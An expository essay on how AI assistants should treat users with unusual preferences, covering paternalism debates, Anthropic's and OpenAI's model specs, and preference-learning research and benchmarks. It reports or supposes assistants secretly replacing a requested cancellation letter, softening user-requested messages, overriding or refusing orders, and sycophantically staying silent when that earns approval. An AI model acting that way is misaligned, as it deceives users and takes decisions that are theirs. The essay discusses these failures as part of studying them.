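Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to this in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). The standard assumes that inside each fallible person there is a rational agent with consistent preferences, and that errors stop this agent from getting what it wants. Economists then try to recover the inner agent's preferences by removing the effects of error from the person's choices, which Infante and colleagues call preference purification. But psychologists have found that people's choices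 depend on context, without finding a set of consistent preferences underneath.

Suppose a cafeteria diner takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. With perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, the diner could work out exactly what the cake would do to their health, but flawless reasoning wouldn't settle how much the pleasure of eating it should count against that. If the cake is still more appealing at the front, the diner may keep choosing differently in the two cases without making a mistake.

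The objection also applies to the way AI researchers model users. In a model of a noisily rational user, the reward function corresponds to the inner rational agent. An assistant that dismisses the saver's upgrades as noise has already decided which of the saver's choices are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's result, described earlier, means that the assistant cannot make this decision from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

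The best reply comes from Daniel Hausman, one of the writers Infante and colleagues criticise. He argued in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that we can correct people's errors without assuming an inner agent of this kind. We can recognise a particular mistake without knowing everything a perfectly rational version of the person would want. When the traveller wants to be home for dinner but misreads the timetable, we can see the mistake just by knowing the goal and checking the timetable.

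Sunstein makes a similar reply in *"Better Off, as Judged by Themselves"* (2018). People often already have a clear aim that the nudge helps them achieve, as when a driver enters an address into a navigation system. Others admit to a self-control problem and would welcome help. Sunstein concedes that some people would be content with either outcome, or come to like whatever the nudge leads them to choose. For them, the standard doesn't identify one best nudge.

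This reply works well for the misread timetable but less well for the saver. The saver's repeated upgrades conflict with the goal they stated in January, and the assistant needs a reason to believe the statement over the upgrades. The saver may regret the upgrades, or they may have found that they value a good night's sleep more than an earlier move and never told the assistant. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes giving people more opportunities to get what they want when they want it, whether or not their wants are consistent over time. An assistant that followed this proposal would keep both fares on the list and book the one the saver picked.

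### Wants shaped by deprivation

Deprivation can shape what people want. This complicates the case for deference, which has so far assumed that people's wants are really their own. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls such wants adaptive preferences, which form when people stop wanting what they can't have without noticing the change. Someone who deliberately learns to be content with less is doing something different, because they know what they have given up.

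In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen describes a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, that asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half of the widowers described it as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although they were, if anything, more deprived. The survey asked about health rather than preferences, but low expectations may also lead people to ask for little.

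A user who has cared for a sick parent for ten years without a break might tell an assistant that they don't like holidays and dismiss every suggestion of one. If each dismissal is informed and calm, it passes Feinberg's test. Thaler and Sunstein's standard doesn't obviously help, because the user might say the same thing with full attention and complete self-control. If the assistant defers completely and never mentions holidays again, it helps keep the user in the situation that may have produced the preference, but if it books a week away against their wishes, it overrules someone who has already had little say over their own life.

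Serene Khader looks for a way between these in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person probably would not have formed under better ones. Khader doesn't conclude that people with such preferences can't choose for themselves. She wants development workers to talk with them about what they value and what would have to change. The assistant could tell the carer that a local service provides a week's cover, ask whether this makes a difference, and leave the decision to the carer.

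Khader's conditions don't depend on how common a preference is. To suspect adaptation, we need evidence that the person lacked alternatives and is worse off for it. Elster also asks whether the person could have had the other option. The traveller could have booked the five-hour flight at about the same fare but chose the nine-hour one, so a lack of options didn't produce the preference.

Adaptive preferences may be typical ones. If most people in a deprived group have learned to expect little, a language model trained on what they write and say will treat low expectations as normal for the group. A carer who wants nothing would then fit the model's common-sense prior, while one who asks for a month abroad might not. An assistant that used surprise to detect adaptive preferences would therefore question the second carer rather than the first.

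People can also misuse the idea of adaptive preference to dismiss lives they don't understand. Elizabeth Barnes discusses disabled people who say they are happy with their lives in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). Others often explain this away as adaptation, but Barnes points out that this explanation already assumes disability makes a life worse, which is what the disabled person's testimony disputes. An assistant that assumed a nine-hour flight must be worse than a five-hour one could likewise explain away anything the traveller said.

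### Preferences as the wrong target

The writers discussed so far argue about which preferences deserve respect, but Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues question the focus on preferences itself in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They reject three assumptions common among alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend: that human behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of preferences, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should therefore satisfy the preferences of its user, or some combination of everyone's.

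Their main point is that people build preferences, often on the spot, from more basic values and reasons such as loyalty, health or curiosity. A record that the traveller prefers flight A to flight B leaves out the reason, which is why three work trips were such weak evidence about the family holiday.

Preferences can also be incomplete. Suppose the traveller can either stop in the city where their daughter lives or get home in time for an old friend's birthday, and can't say which is better. If they valued the two equally, a $10 discount on either would settle the choice. It doesn't, so the options aren't equal, but neither is better. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers must be either equal or ranked. An assistant that relies on those numbers will therefore miss that the traveller faces a hard choice.

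Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected could agree on. A good travel agent books what the client orders, mentions that the connecting airport has closed, and asks before spending the client's money. A tutor has a different job. The programmer in Yang's collection who was delighted when an assistant refused to write the complete code had in effect asked it to be a tutor. Such standards also cover cases that Mill's focus on compulsion leaves out. An assistant that declines to book the long flight may not have compelled the traveller to do anything, but it has failed to do the job it took on.

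The proposal has its own difficulties. The role of a general-purpose assistant is only a few years old, so there has been much less time to work out what it owes users than what travel agents owe their clients. If developers set its standards by asking what most people would accept, the standards may suit typical users best unless they include a rule for users who want something different. The assistant would also still need to find out what each user wants, as a good travel agent does, even if satisfying preferences isn't its ultimate goal.

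### Where the positions part

Applied to the three users, the positions lead to roughly these responses.

| Position | Traveller who likes long flights | Football supporter | Saver who keeps upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Book the flight | Warn them if they may not know the cost, then book | Remind them of the goal, then book |
| Feinberg | Book the flight | Make sure they know the total cost, then book | Check that the upgrade is deliberate, then book |
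| Conly | Book the flight | Book, if football matters as much as they say | Refuse the upgrade if nothing milder works and the benefit outweighs the cost |
| Thaler and Sunstein | Put the long flight first | Show the season's total next to the fare | Put economy first and keep the upgrade one tap away |
| Infante and colleagues | Book the flight | Book the flight | Book the seat they choose now |
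| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Book, as a good travel agent would | Book, and mention cheaper fares | Depends on whether they asked for help with booking or with saving |

No position in the dispute about paternalism supports overriding the traveller. That dispute concerns people who may be harming themselves or defeating their own aims, and a harmless taste does neither, however rare it is. An assistant that keeps steering such a user back to the short flight can't claim to be acting for the user's good, and can say at most that it misjudged what the user wanted.

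The supporter's case is harder because the cost is real. Under most of the positions, the assistant would still book the flight if the supporter knows what the season costs and means what they say. People defend habits they privately regret, so one cheerful answer at the checkout is weak evidence that the supporter endorses the habit. It would be stronger evidence if the assistant showed them the season's total at a quiet moment and they still wanted to go. After that, further warnings would mostly be nagging.

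These writers disagree most about the saver because they differ on how much authority the January goal should have. Conly would enforce it if the benefit were large enough, and Thaler and Sunstein would arrange the options to favour it. Infante and colleagues see no reason why it should outrank what the saver wants today. Mill and Feinberg avoid the problem by letting the saver decide each time, although the saver may regret the same choice every month.

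The saver can settle much of this in advance. The assistant could point out that four upgrades have used $1,600 of the planned savings and ask whether the goal still stands. If it does, the assistant could offer to hide upgrades or to wait a day before buying one. The saver would be choosing these limits, and even Infante and colleagues should have no objection as long as the saver can lift them. If the goal has changed, the assistant should update its notes and stop mentioning the house.

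### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training them. Anthropic published the document in January 2026 and promised to keep an up-to-date version online. The version on its website in late November 2026 still opened with almost the same preface.

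Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, takes a position on autonomy close to John Stuart Mill's. It says Claude should respect a user's right to decide about "things within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it that way. If a user chooses a legal but very dangerous activity or a risky personal venture, Claude may express concern but should accept that the decision belongs to the user.

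The same document asks Claude to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". It tries to reconcile these aims by considering what users would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case relying on Claude does them no harm. That changes if they have said they want to improve their own skills. By analogy, the saver's stated goal gives Claude a reason to mention the upgrades, although the document doesn't say what Claude should do if the saver upgrades anyway.

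Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life to avoid imposing its own idea of a good life. Askell and colleagues take from this wisdom that moralising is disrespectful and that enabling unhealthy patterns is corrosive. These two concerns can conflict when a user is unusual, because accumulated wisdom is mostly about typical lives. The supporter's season, for example, may look like an unhealthy pattern to people who don't care about football. Askell and colleagues limit this risk by telling Claude not to assume too much about what users "really" want and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

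Askell and colleagues also say that Claude must not create false impressions, including by selective emphasis, or persuade people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or biases. Claude could probably still list the economy fare first, but it could not describe the upgrade in deliberately gloomy terms. One of their reasons, which resembles Mill's fear of custom, is to avoid a "homogenization of views". Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

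Another piece of advice could help or hurt atypical users. Because many people send similar messages, Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same one and choose the best response for all of them. They offer this mainly for requests that could be dangerous. If Claude applied it to flights and simply followed the majority, the 950 users who prefer short flights would decide what the other 50 get. But the exercise covers everyone who might plausibly send that message *in that context*, and few people who send it after booking three long flights in a row will be typical. The exercise therefore favours the traveller only if Claude includes those bookings in the context it imagines.

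OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand human intentions and values, because instructions don't cover every situation. The new version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and says models should strengthen it. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations and memories to understand a person's preferences.

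The Spec warns against acting on a guess about the user's hidden rational self. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's. The model should still consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. If a user might later regret an angry email, the model can mention this and help them reflect. But it must not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. A model may therefore use Thaler and Sunstein's standard to decide what to bring up, but not to make the user's decision.

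The saver's upgrades are much like the angry email, so the model should mention the house and then book the seat. The guidance on context matters more for the traveller. Mowshowitz summarises it as saying that a model should use what it knows about the user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request. Three long work flights are therefore a good reason to put a long flight first for the next work trip, but not a reason to ignore a request for a short one.

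Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case because nearly everyone would welcome a moment to pause before sending it. A better test of whether the model can stop raising an issue would be a user who is trying to save money but has already thought about the upgrade and is making it for the fifth time.

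Neither company claims that its models always behave as described. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude. In Yang's tests, models softened messages users had asked them to write, which is hard to reconcile with either document. His experiment with the investment letters also shows why a plausible guess is not enough. Many participants who got the cancellation they requested later wished they had suspended the investment instead. An assistant that had secretly written a suspension letter for everyone would have matched those participants' later wishes, gone against the wishes of the rest, and left all of them believing they had made the decision themselves.

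## Training an assistant to learn from atypical users

Telling a model to respect unusual tastes won't help the traveller if the model can't work out from three bookings that they like long flights. Most models in the flight task learned little from users' choices, and better prompts barely helped. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little more on examples of the behaviour developers want, helped a good deal. The results depend on what the examples contain and which users appear in them.

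### Copying good guesses instead of right answers

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models in two ways. Both used 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each of the 624 simulated users, and trained the model to reproduce the assistant's recommendations. In the first version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the second, which the researchers call Bayesian teaching, the recommendations came from the exact Bayesian assistant, which is often wrong at first.

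Copying the flawed recommendations worked better than copying the right answers. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds, including on two tasks that weren't in the training.

| Task and model | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights, Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
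| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping, Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The hotel task is much like the flight task with different features. The shopping task differs more, because it uses descriptions of real products, and its users have goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt. Models fine-tuned directly on shopping conversations reached 81% to 84%, so training on flights alone gave between half and two thirds of the improvement from direct training.

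A model learns better from copying an ideal learner's guesses, even when some are wrong, than from being trained on the right answers. One likely reason is that the right answer early in a conversation often depends on something the model can't know yet. Under the earlier assumptions, 83% of travellers who have made one long booking prefer short flights and 17% prefer long ones, but their conversations look identical so far. A model trained on the right answers sees contradictory examples and has to work out how common each preference is. An ideal learner that knew these figures would recommend the short flight every time, so a model copying it would need far fewer examples. With enough data, both kinds of training should lead to the same recommendation.

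Training on mistakes doesn't help by itself. Gemma reached only 45% when the researchers trained it on right answers with 40% of them replaced by random errors. A wrong recommendation was useful only if it had been a good guess at the time. The starting assumptions of the Bayesian assistant that taught Gemma mattered less. Gemma still reached 71% when those assumptions matched its own original ones, and 66% when they were the opposite.

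Bayesian teaching also increased how often Gemma's recommendations matched its own ratings of the user's preferences, from 46% to 81%. Qwen improved much less, from 21% to 35%. Training Gemma on the Bayesian assistant's estimates of users' preferences as well as its recommendations raised Gemma's accuracy to 78%, close to the Bayesian assistant's own 81%.

### Which users the training includes

Untrained Gemma's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points for each unit of distance between a user's tastes and the model's prior. After Bayesian teaching, accuracy rose slightly with distance, by about 1.5 points. But the drop also disappeared when the researchers trained Gemma on the right answers, so the Bayesian assistant's guesses can't be the reason.

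The mix of users in the training data is a more likely explanation. Long and short flights were equally popular among the simulated users, so a model that assumed everyone had the usual taste would often have been wrong. Qiu and colleagues did not try a training set with a realistic mix. If a company trained a model on its own booking records, most of the users would prefer short flights, and the model might learn to assume that preference.

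An assistant trained on equal numbers learns to treat both tastes as equally common, so after a real user books one long flight, it will put the probability that they like long flights at 80%. Among 100 real travellers, under the earlier assumptions, 4 of the 5 who like long flights will book one on their first trip, and so will 19 of the 95 who don't. The assistant will recommend a long flight to all 23 and be wrong about 19. With the correct prior, it would recommend the short flight to all 23 and be wrong only about the 4 atypical users who like long flights. A developer might avoid this trade-off by training on several populations and telling the model how common each taste is in each one.

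With the flight study's 500 real participants, the fine-tuned models improved from round to round, and Bayesian teaching consistently worked better than training on the right answers. But Bayesian teaching outperformed the original models only in some model families, because most participants had common tastes that a model could guess without fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned Gemma was also more accurate than the Bayesian assistant it was trained to imitate when simulated users chose wrongly between 10% and 60% of the time. The Bayesian assistant assumes that users never choose wrongly, so a single mistake can permanently rule out a user's real preferences.

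### What Bayesian teaching changes inside the model

A model could learn to copy good recommendations without estimating what the user wants. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for such an estimate in Qiu and colleagues' fine-tuned models, mainly Gemma. The version trained with Bayesian teaching recommended the same flight as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. When the Bayesian-taught version disagreed, it usually favoured the Bayesian assistant's second choice, giving that flight an average probability of 52%, compared with 17% for the third choice.

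The probes began to recover the Bayesian assistant's beliefs from the fine-tuned models in the middle of the network, between layers 15 and 25 of 42 (layers are the successive stages in which a model processes text). The probes were more accurate on the version trained with Bayesian teaching.

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so the researchers tested whether changing a belief would change the recommendation. To create a belief that the user likes long flights, for example, they averaged the model's internal activity over the 500 training conversations in which the Bayesian assistant gave that preference the highest probability. They then blended the average into the model's activity in other conversations. The model's recommendation should have changed only when the new belief would have changed the Bayesian assistant's recommendation. The version trained with Bayesian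 teaching scored 77%, and the version trained on right answers scored 52%, close to chance. Blending in random values had almost no effect. The first version's beliefs therefore affect its recommendations to some extent. The belief seems to be spread widely through the model, because a change at a single layer and position had no effect.

In another test, the researchers chose flights by applying the Bayesian assistant's formula to the beliefs their probes had found. For the version with Bayesian teaching, this raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant only from 84% to 86%, so most of its remaining errors came from its beliefs. For the other version, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had learned more about users than its recommendations showed.

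The version trained on right answers also appears to be overconfident, judging by a rough comparison of averages. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, it gave the flight it recommended an average probability of 72% but was right only 61% of the time. The version trained with Bayesian teaching gave its recommendation 74% and was right 76% of the time. For the overconfident version, a question that settled the matter would raise the chance of being right by about 39 percentage points, but by its own estimate the gain would be only about 28, so it would ask too rarely.

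Tsvilodub and colleagues are more critical. They consider both versions too decisive, because the Bayesian assistant gives its first choice a probability of only 46%. But that figure depends on how they convert the assistant's scores into probabilities, and the assistant's first choice is right about 81% of the time.

### Removing the familiar clues

When opposite tastes are equally common in training, assuming the usual taste doesn't help a model, so it has to learn from the user's choices. An earlier method, symbol tuning, used the same principle. The tests with flipped labels showed that training models to follow instructions had made them worse at following examples that contradicted their expectations. To reverse this, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, fine-tuned instruction-trained versions of Google's PaLM on 22 sets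 of classification examples. They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary words, numbers and strings of letters. If favourable film reviews are labelled "foo", the model can learn what "foo" means only from the examples.

The researchers then tested the models with flipped labels on tasks that weren't in the training. Accuracy rose by 26.5 points for the smallest model and by about 34 for the two larger ones, although the training had included no flipped labels. Accuracy returned to its level before instruction training, or slightly above it, but on average was still no better than guessing. If training on preferences had the same effect, an assistant would stop persistently recommending short flights but wouldn't reliably recommend long ones.

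Wei and colleagues also found that the smallest model lost 6 to 7 points on tasks with ordinary labels, while the larger models gained 1 to 4. These models are old, and labels are different from preferences, but the results suggest that a large enough model can learn to rely more on examples without losing its common sense.

### Testing a guess by simulating it

A system can also get better at inferring preferences without changing the model. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) prompts a language model to guess a user's preferences, then tests the guess by simulating what a user with those preferences would choose. Suppose the system guesses that the traveller likes cheap flights. Using this guess, it picks the five-hour flight over the nine-hour one, which has about the same fare. The traveller picked the nine-hour flight, so the language model revises the guess to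 explain the difference. The system then chooses again, and repeats this until its choice matches the traveller's or it has revised the guess three times.

PREDICT also splits each guess into parts, so "likes long overnight flights" becomes "likes long flights" and "likes overnight flights." The language model compares each part with the user's other choices and scores it from −2 for a strong contradiction to 2 for strong support. After at least two checks, the system drops any part with an average score below 0.25.

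This suits atypical users because the system tests its guesses against the user's own choices rather than by how common the taste is. But the loop stops as soon as the simulated choice matches the real one. A guess that the traveller likes long flights matches all three work bookings, so the system has no reason to consider the daughter in the layover city. The later checks can catch some of these errors. If two work bookings strongly support a liking for long flights and two holiday bookings strongly contradict it, the average is zero and the system drops the guess. Rejecting the broad rule is correct, but the system still has to find the narrower rule about work trips.

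The researchers tested PREDICT on a simple object-collecting game and on writing summaries and emails. Each simulated user provided five examples. For the writing tasks, the researchers chose preferences that a language model wouldn't follow by default, such as a summary written as a screenplay. On a scale where 0 means knowing nothing about the user and 100 means knowing their true preferences, the researchers credit the loop with adding 9 points. Checking guesses against other examples added between 1.6 and 7 points, depending on the task.

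PREDICT did no better on emails than just showing the model the user's earlier texts, and it did worse on summaries. Describing a preference in words evidently loses some of what the examples contain. Combining the descriptions with the examples worked best. The full method also processed about six times as much text as a version that made a single guess and didn't check it.

### When a rejected answer suits someone

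Ordinary preference data records which of two answers raters chose but not why, so a model trained on it learns nothing about who might have liked the rejected one. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked language models to describe a person who would prefer each answer. In one set of advice questions, the people who would prefer the chosen answers were often "meticulous" and wanted detail, while those who would prefer the rejected answers were direct and wanted brevity. Three doctoral students rated 80 of these descriptions and found both kinds plausible, but thought those for the rejected answers applied to fewer people.

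The researchers then trained a small Llama model to answer a question for a particular person, using only the chosen answers and descriptions of the people who would prefer them. Adding the rejected answers, which were of lower quality on average, helped little. Even someone who prefers a poor short answer to a good long one would presumably like a good short answer best.

The researchers tested the model with the descriptions of people who would prefer the rejected answers. An automatic judge compared its replies with those of a model that had ordinary preference training and saw the same description in its prompt. The judge rated quality and fit to the person. When the two ratings are averaged and ties are left out, the new model won about 62% of comparisons for people with the less common preferences and 57% for people with the more common ones. Learning to tailor answers to common tastes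 seems to have helped it with uncommon ones too.

The judge agreed with human ratings of how well a reply fitted the person only 62% of the time. In a smaller test, eight students wrote 144 descriptions and rated the replies themselves. The new model's replies were clearly better tailored on one set of questions and slightly better on another.

Balepur and colleagues also found that the model would adapt to almost any description, including ones designed to produce inaccurate or biased answers, which they regard as sycophancy. A description of a taste can resemble a description of a false belief. The model should use "prefers flights that land before dinner" to choose a flight, but it should check the timetable when given "knows that the nine-hour flight lands before dinner". The researchers suggest adding descriptions that the model should learn not to follow.

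Their method needs somebody to describe the user in words, which people can't always do. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) learns from the user's choices instead. The user answers a questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions by picking one of several responses to each. A language model reads the questionnaire without seeing the user's picks and lists 20 features on which the responses differ, such as how humorous they are. A smaller model scores every response on each feature. The system then uses the softmax formula to find the feature weights that best explain the user's picks, and trains a personal version of the assistant with the resulting reward function.

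One of the simulated users was Grog, an aggressive half-orc barbarian from a role-playing game. GPT-4o had written the available responses, and few of them suited Grog. The ones labelled as his preferences scored only 2.87 out of 5 for how well they fitted the character, compared with an average of 3.46 across all characters. The trained model's own responses for Grog scored 3.30, against an average of 3.55. The system had learned which features Grog favoured, so the model could write responses that showed those features more strongly than any of the options did. Similarly, if a traveller always took the longest of several short flights, an assistant could infer that they might enjoy a nine-hour one. But it can only do this for features on its list, and a generated list of flight features is unlikely to include anything about the traveller's daughter.

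### Minority preferences and the side effects of personalization

A method that works well on average can still serve atypical users badly. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three sets of preference data. One set had eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority's choice between two answers only 33% of the time. The paper discusses how three of the methods performed for this user.

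| Method | Result for the minority user |
|---|---|
| One reward model trained on everyone's choices | Missed this user's preferences |
| A separate reward model for each user | Preserved them |
| A shared reward model that also learns what is particular to each user | Preserved them partly |

The shared model had the highest average accuracy of all the methods, up to 6% above separate models. A developer who chose by average accuracy would therefore pick a method that served this user worse than a separate model would. The evidence on minority preferences is limited because it comes from one simulated user.

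Separate models also need a lot of data from each person. Dong and colleagues tested methods on new users who had each provided only 30 to 300 comparisons. The best method was trained on many users to predict preferences from a few examples, and it performed nearly as well as separate models trained on 100,000 comparisons. But the researchers' summary rates this method as unfair to minority users, so a method that adapts quickly to new users may still adapt poorly to unusual ones.

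Personalization also had side effects. The researchers took a reward model that was already good at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers and fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences. When those preferences came from the two datasets where users often disagreed, the model's accuracy on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. With the third dataset, where users mostly agreed, accuracy hardly changed. The tests covered reward models rather than finished assistants, but an assistant trained with a damaged reward model would probably share some of its faults. A user who prefers blunt answers could end up with an assistant that is also worse at refusing dangerous requests.

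Developers could reduce this risk by limiting what a user's choices can change. In FaST, these choices set only the weights on 20 features, so a developer could score safety separately and keep that score the same for everyone.

### Rewarding the right response

The training methods described so far teach a model to follow unusual preferences, but not when to defer, ask or keep to its prior. The flight task rules out asking, because its prompt includes instructions to use best judgement and not to say that more information is needed. The simulated users in its training data also never make mistakes, so the model gets no practice in distinguishing mistakes from unusual preferences.

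A simulation could teach all three responses if the designer gave each simulated user a reason for their choices. Some would like long flights, some would have misread the timetable, and others would have an employer who pays for only one airline. Because the designer knows these reasons, training can reward the booking each user would want if they had the facts right. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct booking and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question, as in the earlier calculation. The model would then do best by asking whenever it expects the answer to raise the booking reward by more than 0.1, and otherwise acting on its posterior. The penalty for a wrong booking should vary during training. Otherwise, the model might learn to stop asking at a fixed level of confidence, even when a ticket is non-refundable.

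With real users, the developer doesn't know the reason behind a choice and needs another signal. The easiest one to collect is the user's immediate approval of the response. Suppose 100 travellers order the nine-hour flight, 20 of them only because they have misread when it lands. All 100 are pleased if the assistant books it without comment. If the assistant first states the arrival time and lets them decide, everyone gets the right flight, but the interruption lowers their rating by 0.1.

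| Response | Average approval at booking | Average satisfaction after the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Book without comment | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| State the arrival time, then let the traveller decide | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A model trained on approval at booking would learn to say nothing about the arrival time, because the 20 mistaken travellers are as pleased as the others. This silence is sycophancy, and it looks the same as respect for the other 80 travellers' tastes. If more than 10% of the travellers are mistaken, a model trained on satisfaction after the trip would learn to mention the arrival time.

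Whose approval the developer collects also matters. If other people rate the assistant's recommendations, most will prefer the five-hour flight, so the assistant will be trained to treat the traveller's preference as an error. Having the traveller rate the recommendations on the spot avoids this, but the training can then mistake a choice the traveller made in error for a real preference.

Satisfaction after the trip is a better signal than immediate approval, but an assistant trained on it alone would learn to override people. In the earlier example, the assistant that did best on average booked a short flight on the first trip whatever the traveller ordered, which was wrong for everyone who liked long flights. Such an assistant might also learn to replace what people asked for without telling them, as happened with the investment letters in Yang's experiment. To prevent this, the developer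 could set a fixed rule that the assistant carries out confirmed orders, with exceptions for serious harm, and use the reward only to shape what it recommends, points out and asks.

A model rewarded directly for asking questions can earn that reward with questions that don't change its decisions. The reward should instead depend on whether the answer improved the decision. In the simulated cooking tasks, a model trained to ask questions asked far more of them than REVOIR did but satisfied fewer preferences.

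If developers give atypical users extra weight in the reward, the model may learn to ask questions that most users don't need. Suppose 5 of 100 new travellers like long flights. Recommending the short flight to everyone fails those 5 and loses 5 points, while asking all 100 loses 10, so the model learns not to ask. If the 5 counted three times as much, failing them would lose 15 points and asking everyone would lose 11. The model would then ask every new traveller, and 95 of the 100 would gain nothing from it. Without the extra weight, the model would still learn to ask after a traveller's first long booking, when the question is worth 0.17 points, as long as its training includes enough atypical users for it to learn what that booking means.

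## Testing whether an assistant handles atypical users well

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an assistant learns from unusual choices. If 95% of travellers prefer short flights, an assistant that recommends the short flight to everyone is right 95% of the time without learning anything. An assistant that is right for 99% of typical travellers and 19% of atypical ones also averages 95%, as does one that is right for 95% of both groups. Qiu and colleagues had to score users at different distances from Gemma's prior separately to discover that Gemma did worse for those far from it.

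Testing more randomly chosen people adds few atypical users. A sample of 200 travellers would include only about ten. If the assistant is right for half of all atypical travellers, the share measured in that sample could fall anywhere between about 20% and 80% by chance. A useful test therefore has to include many atypical users on purpose.

Averages may also mislead people who are choosing between models. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall one was 0.43 with one ranking method and 0.04 with another. Tastes surely differ, but some of these users had voted only 25 times, which is very little evidence for ranking 20 models. Both methods used the same votes,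 so the gap between their results suggests that much of the disagreement is noise.

### Following a preference the user has revealed

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a test built from 1,000 preferences, each paired with a later request. The researchers expressed each preference in three ways, making 3,000 pairs. They chose requests whose usual answer would probably go against the preference, as when someone who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. A model therefore can't score well by giving everyone the typical recommendation. The researchers also inserted up to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated conversation between the preference and the request.

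How users expressed a preference made a large difference. With almost no unrelated conversation between the preference and the later request, Claude 3 Sonnet followed 80% of the preferences that users stated outright, 41% of those they revealed by accepting or rejecting options, and 19% of those they mentioned in passing. When the researchers added one sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences, these figures rose to 99%, 90% and 93%. The model could evidently infer most of the preferences that users didn't state outright, but it usually didn't follow them without the reminder.

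The models followed fewer preferences as conversations got longer. After ten unrelated turns, most of the models followed fewer than 10% of preferences without a reminder. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models tested, followed 71% of preferences in restaurant recommendations after ten turns but only 5% after 300. With the reminder, it followed 43% after 300 turns.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used PrefEval to compare ways of giving a model memory, mostly with the small model Qwen 2.5 7B. Accuracy ranged from 32% to 89% for stated preferences and from 26% to 69% for implied ones, the kind a traveller reveals by booking flights. The best system was about 20 points worse on implied preferences.

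The right response in PrefEval is always to follow the user's preference. A model that treated every rejected option as a lasting dislike would score well, but with real users it would also mistake slips for preferences.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a real preference should not guide the answer. Each of its 1,227 pairs places the same preference and request in two situations, and the preference suits only one of them. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation they can afford hand-poured coffee, and in the other they have only enough credit for coffee from an urn.

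Eight recent models either picked from four prepared replies or wrote their own. For three of them, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model responded correctly to both situations, and the percentage in which its own replies used the preference both times.

| Model | Right in both, picking a reply | Right in both, writing a reply | Used the preference in both, writing a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
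| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |

The gap between picking an answer and writing one is partly due to scoring. Lu and colleagues left out written answers that offered one option for each situation without committing to either, and a language model judged the rest. But the gap appeared in all eight models, and a stricter instruction about when to apply preferences only raised GPT-6 Astra's score for written replies from 17.9% to 26.8%.

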